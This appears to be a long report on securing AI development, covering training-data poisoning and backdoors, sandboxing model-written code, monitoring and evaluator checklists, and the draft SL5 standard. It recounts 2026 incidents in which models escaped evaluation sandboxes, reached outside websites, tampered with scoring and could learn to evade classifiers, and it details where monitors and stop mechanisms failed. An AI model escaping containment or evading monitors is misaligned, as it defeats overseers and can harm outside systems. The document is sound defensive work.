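Automated screening can scan all incoming data for known trigger phrases, long random strings, malicious code, near-identical documents and sudden surges of text from one source. Hashes show whether a dataset has changed since its last review, which is one way to follow SP 800-218A's advice to confirm the integrity of training data before use. The draft SL5 standard also has a rule on staging external data before it reaches protected systems.

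Screening is much less effective against an attacker who expects it. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack in which the poisoned examples look harmless. A language model failed to filter them out even when told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. In another attack, the poisoned model learned both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising from examples that contained neither. A filter that examines documents one by one has little to detect in such cases.

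Banerjee and Aarne think laboratories probably check the data for later training less strictly than web text, even though an insider who knows the filters could poison it more precisely. If a company trains on customer feedback, a hostile user could also influence this data by repeatedly approving wrong answers.

Larkfield had planned to let no customer supply more than 1% of the 200,000 customer drawings in its training set. That would allow each customer 2,000 drawings, eight times the number of documents in the experiment, so Larkfield instead sets a fixed limit of 100 per customer. Someone still checks each drawing. The limit is a guess because the experiment used text rather than drawings. Larkfield also records which customer supplied each drawing, so that if it later discovers an attack, it can remove all of that customer's drawings and retrain.

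### Integrity as a goal equal to confidentiality

Banerjee and Aarne argue that security work on AI has neglected integrity. Companies have a commercial reason to keep their services available, and RAND has provided a framework for keeping weights confidential, but no comparable framework defines the attackers and levels of protection for integrity. Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary NIST guidance, a centre for sharing information about threats, and new research programmes. They also propose exercises in which US government teams would test laboratories' infrastructure, and others in which security companies would try to poison leading models.

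Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should reveal most sabotage. Subversion ranges from political bias, which is fairly easy to detect, through backdoors to "secret loyalties", in which a model would pursue the attacker's aims without a trigger. They say current models are not capable of secret loyalties but may soon be.

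The evidence of real attacks is thin. The paper's main example relies on the account of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who reports placing text in public code repositories and later using it to bypass the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The paper's most serious scenario, in which a foreign state subverts a coding agent used across the American economy, is fictional and set in 2028. The paper also describes states as the most likely attackers and criminals as having little to gain.

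Larkfield still has to address this problem, even though it has decided not to defend against states. Banerjee and Aarne also list insiders and misaligned agents, which could tamper with the training of a later model, and both are on Larkfield's threat list. Senior executives deserve particular attention because they can often override security rules, so even Larkfield's chief executive cannot alone make the signing service approve a model.

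Treating integrity as an equal goal need not double the cost. Lock files, isolated builds, second reviewers and signatures also make theft harder, and Larkfield needs most of them for SL3 anyway. The extra work is mainly recording where training data came from, screening it and testing models for planted behaviour. Larkfield assigns this work to one engineer, at $250,000 a year, who starts with customers' drawings, the input an outsider can most easily change.

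## Isolating model-written and other untrusted code

Larkfield's pipeline checks depend on knowing where a file came from and who approved it. A program that a model has just written has no publisher, reviewer or history, so the cluster has to run it where it can do little harm.

### Code that nobody reads

Models run programs during training because a program's result is easier to check than fluent prose. Suppose Larkfield trains its model to write short programs that calculate dimensions from a drawing. With 2,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and 20 commands per attempt, one pass produces 640,000 commands. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person about three years of full-time work.

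Evaluations produce less code, but some of it is riskier. Anthropic points out that cybersecurity evaluations favour models that persistently probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, and that testers run these evaluations many thousands of times. With so many attempts, even a rare kind of escape becomes a real possibility.

Badly designed training tasks can increase the danger. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could score well by cheating. In cybersecurity simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own scoring. Several of Anthropic's public models went through the same simulations, and none misbehaved as badly. Anthropic doesn't claim that such tasks explain every incident.

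A sandbox limits the damage bad behaviour can do, even when nobody knows how likely that behaviour is. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the chance of a failure from the harm it could do. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

### Containers and stronger boundaries

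Containers are a weak boundary for this code because they share the host's kernel. Linux has more than 300 system calls, through which programs make requests to the kernel, and any of them may have a flaw. The alternatives reduce what the code shares with the host.

| Boundary | What the code still shares | Overhead | Fit with accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel, drivers and hardware | Almost none | Good, but the code can send requests directly to the host's GPU driver |
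| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | The hardware, and the host's kernel through a much narrower interface | Small for calculations, larger for programs that open many files or connections | Partial: GPU requests still reach the host's driver |
| Micro virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor, the program that divides it between virtual machines | A fraction of a second to start, and memory for a second kernel | Varies: some products have no GPU support, while others give a whole GPU to one virtual machine |
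| Separate machine | The network, and sometimes storage | Idle machines, and minutes to prepare each one | Full |
| Separate network | Only services that someone connects to both networks | Duplicate services and slower work for staff | Full |

A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the untrusted code's requests itself and passes only a few to the real kernel. A micro virtual machine has its own kernel and very few simulated devices, which leaves less software to attack. A separate network does not isolate programs on the same machine from each other, so it is best combined with one of the other boundaries.

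A flaw in Kata Containers, open-source software that runs containers inside micro virtual machines, shows the value of a second boundary. The flaw let code in a container gain administrator rights inside the virtual machine. It did not compromise the host or other containers, according to a February 2026 security advisory cited in Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

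The poor fit with accelerators matters less than it appears from the table, because most programs a model writes can run on ordinary processors, even though the model itself needs GPUs. Larkfield therefore keeps the model on its GPU machines and sends each program to a micro virtual machine on a cheap machine that holds no weights. If each of the 640,000 commands takes two seconds of processor time, the whole pass needs about 356 processor-hours, which costs $18 at five cents an hour. Larkfield could therefore afford a boundary that doubled the running time. Programs that need a GPU run on a separate machine, which Larkfield wipes afterwards.

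Larkfield also runs the scoring program in a separate sandbox. The program reads files the model has produced, and a malformed file could exploit a flaw in the program.

Long tasks make it harder to discard each sandbox after use. In the talk *From fork() to Fleet*, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) explains that an agent needs durable storage and a scheduler that can restore its work wherever there is capacity. Saving a sandbox also saves anything harmful the agent has left in it. Larkfield restores a saved sandbox only for the task that created it and starts other tasks from a clean image.

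Coding agents on employees' laptops need to be isolated differently because they work on the employee's own files. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent enforces limits on file and network access on macOS, Linux and Windows.

"Sandbox" can refer to any of these, so Larkfield has to ask who can override each limit. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* describes a taxonomy from March 2026 that rates seven layers, from compute isolation to logging, for strength from 0 to 4. A limit scores 1 if the program inside can ignore it, as with an unenforced proxy setting. It scores 2 if the program cannot bypass it but an operator could change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly.

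### OpenAI's new rules for research environments

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left an evaluation environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. The same month, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, which happened in another company's misconfigured environment.

OpenAI first paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which workloads could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) sets out the stronger requirements that followed.

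The requirement for stronger sandboxes covers model-written code, other untrusted code, and software that model outputs could compromise, such as Larkfield's scoring program.

OpenAI's redrawn network boundaries have to hold when an intruder compromises one workload. They must also hold when the intruder compromises a supporting service, which is harder to achieve. Suppose Larkfield's sandboxes send measurements to a collector, which forwards them to a dashboard on the office network. An intruder who takes over the collector from a sandbox can then reach the office network. Larkfield changes the collector so that it can only write to a storage folder, and a separate program on the office side reads from that folder. An intruder now has to compromise both programs to reach the office network.

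Two barriers help only if they fail for different reasons. If both run the same software, one flaw may defeat both.

OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges. It is also building automated tests in which its own models continuously attack the boundaries. Its strictest safeguards apply to cybersecurity workloads and to Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have cyber capabilities at the critical level, the highest on its scale.

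### Monitoring and what it costs

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages, so that compute-intensive checks run only on suspicious activity. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. If they flag something suspicious, more powerful automated investigators examine the model's reasoning, tool use and the sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

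In August 2026 this monitoring was compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra it covered every use with tools. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varied widely between workloads. If Larkfield uses 100 GPUs to run agents, monitoring at that rate needs another 20, which cost $960 a day or about $350,000 a year. For low-risk tasks Larkfield uses fixed rules instead, such as an alert for any attempted outside connection.

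In one of two tests of the system, OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitors. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI already knew what the monitors had to find.

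The second test was a real incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as intended, and Diario TI reports that staff cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. An organisation therefore has to test the stop mechanism separately from the alarm.

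Monitors can also miss some of an agent's actions. Outside evaluators who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood in July found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

Anthropic uses a new classifier to block a model's action before it runs if the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to leave it or unexpectedly gets internet access. Anthropic also ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking is safer than only alerting someone when harm can happen within seconds, but a false alarm stops a legitimate run.

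Training needs a different version of the classifier, since a model that earns more reward by avoiding the classifier may learn to evade it. Anthropic says it modified the classifier to avoid creating this incentive, but does not explain how.

### Rules for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators often test models with some safeguards switched off to measure what the models can do. Their environments therefore need at least as much protection as the developer's own. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two of its testing partners had also seen model activity go beyond the intended boundaries. One evaluator may work for several developers, and SecurityWeek links the incidents at Anthropic and Meta to tests by the same security company, Irregular.

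*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) proposed controls for such access in May. The report, written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, drew on 39 experts and sorted risks into seven categories, including model theft, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. None specifically covers a model leaving the evaluator's environment. The report's most useful idea for this problem is to assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both, so that neither assumes the other has checked it.

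In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, evaluations run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop actions outside the test's scope.

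API keys stay outside the sandbox. For example, the sandbox can send requests without a key to a small gateway, which checks that each request is for the permitted model, adds the key and forwards the request. Code in the sandbox can then use the model, but it cannot copy the key and use it elsewhere.

Evaluators should also have the model itself look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by examining its configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely, the sandbox should have no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox should surround the first. Evaluators should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

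One practice is for evaluators to confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent facing an impossible task often looks for a solution outside the permitted scope. Another is to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone has misconfigured the network. In that case, the statement "You do not have internet access" would be false and may lead the model to doubt that the systems it sees are real.

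Finally, a monitor given the scope of the test checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

### A checklist before an evaluation starts

Larkfield combines the two companies' measures into a list that its own staff and any outside evaluator complete before a run.

| Check | Sign of failure |
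|---|---|
| Name the person who can stop the run | Nobody on duty can stop it alone, or the developer and evaluator each expect the other to do it. |
| From inside the sandbox, identify the kernel and the machine | The code is using the host's own kernel, or the machine also holds weights. |
| Try to contact a test server on the internet, by name and by numeric address, through every network interface | The server records any contact, even if no reply gets back. |
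| Try to contact other sandboxes, the control plane and internal services | Anything answers that is not on the approved list. |
| Search files, settings and the cloud's credential service for keys | The search finds a credential that works outside the sandbox. |
| List every service the sandbox can use | A service has its own internet connection, or nobody can explain why the sandbox needs it. |
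| In a test copy, switch off one network control and try the test server again | The server records a contact, so the design depends on a single control. |
| Have the model look for weaknesses and try to leave, under supervision and without internet access | It gets out, or it reports a weakness that nobody has fixed. |
| Complete the task with a known solution under the same limits | The solution needs something the sandbox blocks, or the target is offline. |
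| Read the prompt | It does not list the permitted targets and actions, it states limits as facts, or an invented target has the name of a real website. |
| Make a harmless attempt to break a rule | The monitor misses it, or the alert arrives late. |
| Leave that alert unanswered | The run continues until someone stops it by hand. |
| Start a new sandbox and look for traces of the previous run | It contains files or running programs from that run. |

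Most of these checks follow Anthropic's practices. Listing shared services and switching off one control are based on OpenAI's August rules. Larkfield added the unanswered alert because of what happened at OpenAI in September.

Software can test connections, credentials and alerts in a few minutes before every evaluation. The supervised escape attempt takes an engineer a day, so Larkfield repeats it only when the model, the sandbox software or the network rules change. If any test fails, the evaluation does not start, even if a customer is waiting for the result. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a more capable model may find an escape route that the test missed.

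### Paused and slowed research

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It describes the cost as great but gives no total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites outside experts' estimate that the computing for the investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million.

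Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some of these were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier at the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that pausing some training environments gave it time to add real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

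In an earlier pause in April, before the incidents, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating.

These pauses probably cost more than preparing the environments in advance would have. If Larkfield left its whole cluster idle for two weeks, it would waste about $1.3 million, nearly twice the $750,000 it plans to spend on SL3. The loss would be smaller if other work could use the machines, as some did at OpenAI.

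### Training without the live internet

After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again, for 11 days. It resumed both on 1 October, but decided not to continue training the model involved. It also blocked the route in two independent layers.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, announced that frontier training would have no live internet access. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still use browsers and other tools, but in an "offline world" of stored web pages. They can communicate only with authorised agents. The policy also covers most evaluations, and OpenAI will keep it until better safeguards, which it did not specify, justify wider access.

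The environment is still partly connected, because staff have to run and monitor the experiments. OpenAI had kept some connections to services for measurements, logging and authentication. When it set its own agents to attack the environment, they found vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the network limits.

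The agents also escaped from virtual machines and exchanged messages between machines meant to be isolated. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens, and that OpenAI contributed fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and Moby, the project behind Docker's containers. Every software boundary in Larkfield's comparison therefore needed repairs. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. OpenAI has reserved computing power to continue the attacks, and now uses the results to help decide whether training can proceed.

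These findings bear on a dispute about the July incident. The TechRadar article, by the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that escapes are a distraction and that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. Good configuration removes the easy ways to escape, but OpenAI's agents found flaws in an environment its engineers had spent weeks hardening. The approach in the November statement combines sandboxes, virtual machines and barriers around the whole cluster with monitoring of all internal uses that involve tools.

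Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October after finding more cases of Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, though it judged the effects minimal. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the company restricted live internet access across its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. It moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others. Its updated tools blocked all the reported cases in a test, but the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's replay.

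Complete physical separation would provide stronger isolation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, said it would require research teams to work at data centres around the world, and he doubted that the extra security would be worth it.

Larkfield can easily adopt the offline approach because its agents mostly look up engineering standards. It stores copies of the pages they need and updates them once a month. Tests are easier to repeat on stored pages because the pages do not change between runs, but these tests cannot measure how an agent handles a live website. Larkfield needs to measure this in one test, where an agent orders parts from suppliers, so it runs working copies of the suppliers' sites on its own isolated network.

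## Defending against state attackers

Larkfield accepted the risk from foreign intelligence services because a state would gain little from its weights. A laboratory whose models can do AI research on their own cannot make the same argument, since a rival state might gain years of progress from one theft. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wrote its draft standard for such laboratories.

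### The attacker and the scope of the draft

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker in RAND's highest class, OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The attacker may want the "covered models" (those a laboratory decides need this protection), the research behind them, the data that goes into them or their outputs. The draft aims to keep all of these secret, intact and available. A model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out counts as a kind of insider, but this version has no measures designed for that case.

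The design is mainly intended for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that, at that stage, the laboratory's models are worth more for the research they do inside the company than for the answers it can sell. The design depends on this assumption because no part of the protected network is open to the public. A company that sold access to its best model over the internet would need a second copy outside the network, and a thief would target that copy.

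The draft SL5 standard contains 43 controls, all for measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. A laboratory could therefore meet all 43 and still fall short of SL5. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's baseline for cloud systems that hold classified information. The draft has changed little since March 2026. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), on an apparently unofficial copy of the standard's website, still gives the version as 0.1, with an update on 4 June.

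### A network with no outside connection

The protected network is air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. This is stricter than OpenAI's offline training environment, which kept some connections for logging and authentication. The network can still connect several data centres and offices over encrypted links. Each link passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

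Inside this network, the weight enclaves handle all work that needs direct access to covered weights, including training, inference, fine-tuning and research on a model's internal workings. Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature can run there, and the draft bans notebooks and other interactive coding. Larkfield's researchers would find this much harder to work under than their current rules, which keep notebooks away from the weights but let people start a training job with new code on the same day.

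Automated research can continue under these rules because most experiments do not need the covered model's weights. One experiment could run as follows:

1. The covered model, inside the enclave, writes a plan for an experiment.
2. Software removes the model's intermediate reasoning and sends only the plan out to the wider network.
3. A less capable model there turns the plan into code and runs it on a confined machine with few privileges.
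4. The results go back to the covered model, which plans the next experiment.
5. If an experiment has to change or inspect the covered model itself, its code goes through testing and signing before it enters the enclave.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and two enclaves cannot connect directly over a network. A laboratory that wants to move a large file between them has to carry it on an encrypted disk.

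### One control as the overlay writes it

The limit on outbound data comes from SC-7(10), a control in NIST's catalogue. The draft reprints NIST's text and adds its own guidance underneath.

| Part of the entry | Content for SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration" |
|---|---|
| NIST's control text | "Prevent the exfiltration of information" and "Conduct exfiltration tests", at an interval that the organisation chooses |
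| NIST's discussion | Possible methods, such as disconnecting network interfaces until someone needs them, comparing traffic with its normal volume, and looking for data hidden inside other data |
| Parameter values | None, so each laboratory decides how often to test |
| SL5 guidance | Hardware caps the rate at which data leaves a weight enclave. The laboratory sets the cap according to the model's size and the attackers it expects, and adds monitoring. If the necessary outputs are not much smaller than the model, it needs a different control. |

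Only the last row is new. It gives no figure for the cap, and the draft lists the right threshold among its open questions. Without a figure, two laboratories could both claim to comply with caps a thousand times apart. A single figure would not suit everyone because models differ in size, but a rule that set the shortest acceptable time for a theft would work for any model. A minimum of five years, for example, would mean a cap of about 50 kilobits per second for a 1-terabyte model. That allows roughly 3,000 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for experiment plans but far too little for a large public service.

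### Shielded rooms

All the network's machines and terminals must be in "Red Zones". These rooms follow Intelligence Community Directive 705, the US rules for places where staff handle the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and windows are allowed only where safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can follow a colleague in unnoticed. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are not allowed inside.

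Electronic equipment emits faint radio signals and its power use fluctuates, both of which can reveal what it is processing. The draft calls for shielding around the room and separate power conditioning to block these leaks. Racks that process covered models also get their own shielding, with an attenuation of 100 decibels, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. Thiergart and colleagues justify this second layer by citing both a state's listening equipment and the possibility that an advanced model could deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send a message.

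A laboratory that worries only about stolen weights and keys can follow fewer of the directive's rules than one that also fears sabotage or the theft of research ideas, because spoken conversations matter much more for those additional threats.

### Five tiers of staff vetting

The draft assigns every job to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what the person in that job can access. Everyone fills in a disclosure form based on the one used for US security clearances.

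| Level | Checks and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | A confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel, and accepting two-person approval |
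| SenL-5 | The same interviews, and intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Special rules for people who look after weights, including restrictions after they leave |

The laboratory repeats the vetting checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Since every terminal is in a Red Zone, a researcher who works on the network needs either SenL-5 vetting or a constant SenL-5 escort. In a laboratory with several hundred researchers, SenL-5 staff would no longer be a small group of custodians.

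Private vetting is limited because a company cannot search intelligence files or compel anyone to answer. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible approximation of government clearance and doubt that it is enough against OC5. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* control, as worded after the June update, describes two routes. In one, the government investigates staff and decides who passes, which gives the best assurance but may need a new law. In the other, a laboratory can run the SenL scheme itself.

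Employment law makes it harder for AI companies to vet people themselves. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that in California, where most leading laboratories have their headquarters, an employer that buys an investigative report on someone must tell that person what the inquiry covers and offer them a copy of the report. A suspected agent could then read what the investigators had found. If the government did the checking, it could keep the evidence and give the company only a recommendation.

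Vetting can also keep a laboratory from hiring the people it most wants. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. It recommends judging a person's contacts and conduct, not nationality alone, and matching the depth of the check to the harm the person's access could do. The SenL scheme is similar in principle, but the rule on Red Zones would put ordinary researchers through checks meant for the few people who can move raw weights.

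### Outside data and hardware

Training data, code and web pages still have to enter an air-gapped network. The draft proposes sending them first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors would look for poisoned examples and instructions aimed at a model, and people would review what the detectors flag or cannot classify. The laboratory would also record which version of a detector checked each file, so it can recheck files when the detectors improve.

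The draft acknowledges that no available detector is good enough against a sophisticated attacker, and the poisoning attacks that Banerjee and Aarne describe support this. Staging is still worth having because it blocks crude attacks, records everything that comes in, and prevents an outside server from exchanging messages with malicious code inside.

Hardware is harder to check than data because a chip's circuits are microscopic and the laboratory did not make them. Someone who alters an accelerator at the factory can build in a backdoor that bypasses every other safeguard. The draft follows NIST's guidance on supply chains, which covers the following measures:

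- an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do
- the same security terms for subcontractors as for the main supplier
- more than one source for critical parts where the market allows it
- X-ray and electrical tests to find tampering and counterfeits.

The laboratory also tests a sample of each delivery of accelerators before accepting it, to check that the host machine cannot read the protected memory and that the chip rejects firmware without the manufacturer's signature. These tests find missing or broken features, but would probably not find a backdoor that a state had designed to stay inactive until it received a particular input. Buying from another supplier may not be possible, because few companies make suitable accelerators.

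### How confidential computing and attestation work

An accelerator has to decrypt weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing protects them at that point by confining them to an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot read. Attestation lets the owner check, before handing over the weights, that this area is genuine and runs the right software. In the design that the draft calls for, the process has seven steps:

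1. The manufacturer puts a secret identity key into each accelerator, where other components cannot read it.
2. When the accelerator starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and records a hash of everything it loads.
3. The laboratory's key service sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs the number together with its recorded hashes and sends them back.
4. The key service checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with an approved list. The random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an old one.
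5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key for the weights, encrypted so that only this accelerator can open it.
6. The accelerator blocks the host machine from a region of memory and decrypts the weights there.
7. The accelerator encrypts its results before it lets the host read them. It also encrypts everything it sends to other accelerators, after checking their identity in the same way.

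An intruder who controls the host's operating system, or a dishonest administrator at the cloud provider, would then see only encrypted data. The protection does not help if the approved software itself leaks the weights, because attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe.

Commercial products provide part of this. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists confidential computing from AWS, Intel and AMD, and a confidential mode on NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. It notes that most work so far concerns inference, although training involves equally valuable files, and that the products have no common attestation format. A laboratory that uses several kinds of chip therefore has to write a separate check for each.

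The draft also finds gaps in the chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the machine's main processor. The draft recommends that the accelerator control both, so that an attacker who breaks into the processor does not also gain access to the accelerator.

A second gap is that approved operations can be dangerous in combination. Suppose one operation copies a block of numbers into a buffer and another sends the buffer's contents to the host as a result. Both are normal, but someone who runs them in that order on the model's weights can copy the weights out. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has the accelerator's firmware check that operations run in an approved sequence. Alternatively, engineers can merge many small operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. This does not need the chip maker's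 cooperation, but researchers who change their code every day would have to repeat the verification after each change.

### Attacks on the machine itself

Vendors do not promise that these products will stop physical attacks. Cloud customers mainly want protection from other software and from remote administrators, and can assume that guards keep strangers away from the racks. Stopping an attacker who opens the machine would require stronger memory encryption that hides repeated data and detects when someone has put back old data, but this encryption slows the machine and uses more memory.

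In 2025, academic teams placed small circuit boards between a server's processor and its memory modules to observe or replay the encrypted data that passed through. In one attack, TEE.fail, researchers used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine pass for a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which relies on the processor. These attacks did not read the GPUs' own memory, which sits in the same package as the chip and is harder to tap.

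Attackers do not always need to open the machine. Cybernetica's (2025) overview of published attacks on SGX, Intel's older confidential-computing system, has a section on attacks based on power-use measurements.

Confidential computing is most useful against attackers, including states, who get in over the network. It is a poor substitute for guards, because a technician bribed by a state could fit a small circuit board during a repair. The draft therefore requires tamper protection around the computing cores and memory as well as the key store. The chip should detect attempts to open it and may respond by erasing its secrets. Standard commercial accelerators do not offer this level of protection.

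*AI Security Priorities* goes further by proposing a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the calculations and accepts only a few kinds of request. It would have no operating system or general-purpose software to attack. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone and expect the whole device to take several years. Even a perfect module would not stop a customer from collecting its answers and training an imitation on them.

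### The case for starting now, and the cost

The timetable depends on how long chips and buildings take. A security feature has to be in an accelerator's design before the design goes to the factory, so a laboratory that asks for it later has to wait for another generation of chips. The task force wants laboratories to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to, and to have this ability by 2028 or 2029. In a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) hoped to reach this goal within three years.

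The urgency comes from forecasts of AI progress. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* cites predictions of artificial general intelligence within one to three years. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic considers it plausible that by early 2027 its systems could fully automate, or greatly speed up, the work of large research teams. If that happens, SL5 will arrive at least a year too late, even on the task force's schedule. Laboratories would then need interim measures that work in existing buildings, such as tighter limits on outbound data.

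These measures could greatly hinder research. A researcher who now tries four small code changes a day on a model could try only one if testing and signing took a day. Training across several sites might become impossible, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a laboratory could do some reinforcement learning with one exchange a day on physical disks, but they describe the idea as speculative. The single-building rule would be especially expensive for a company that has already spread its accelerators over several sites.

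The best argument for preparing early is that much of this cost begins only when the rules come into force. Suppose shielded construction adds $50 million to a new data centre, and the laboratory sees a one-in-five chance of needing it before it could build another. The extra spending is worthwhile if the shielding, when needed, would prevent a loss of more than $250 million. Gekker and colleagues value the research investment in model weights at billions. This calculation overstates the value of shielding, which would not stop every theft by itself, but the potential loss is far above the $250 million threshold. Banning notebooks two years early would bring no similar benefit, because a laboratory can do that in a week.

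Several of the draft's open questions affect what a laboratory should build first.

| Open question | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|
| Can a state break encrypted links between distant sites? | Whether one network can safely cover several sites |
| Will accelerators with the required features be on sale in time? | Whether weights stay safe when an intruder controls the host |
| Does an enclave need its own rack, room or building? | The cost of construction |
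| How can distant sites isolate shared power, cooling and fire systems? | Whether a laboratory can rent part of a building |
| Is it enough for a laboratory's own security chief to certify its rooms? | How far outsiders can trust a claim of SL5 |

### Anthropic's experiments with isolation

Anthropic's roadmap is the best public evidence on whether a leading laboratory could work this way. In April 2026 the company began two long-range security projects: a mock research environment with extreme security, and a way to prove which model had produced an answer.

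On 5 May Anthropic postponed the first deadline from mid-May to the end of September because it needed the same people to improve its ordinary security. It added that early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within the one to two years in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By 19 October, Anthropic had built prototypes of its main workflows under air-gapped conditions and had looked into the systems that would take longest to adapt. It had also listed the controls it would need, begun to introduce them, and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon. A second project had produced a prototype that checks whether answers in the live service come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic now signs all its internal token traffic, which has already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

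These results weaken the doubts raised in May but do not remove them. Anthropic built the prototypes mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, but the roadmap omits that figure, which matters most to a company deciding whether to go further. The prototypes also lacked matching physical security, though the October update added it to Anthropic's goals for July 2027, as the company builds more of its own data centres. Isolated inference is probably the easiest part, because it runs a fixed program with small inputs and outputs, while researchers constantly need new code, data and tools.

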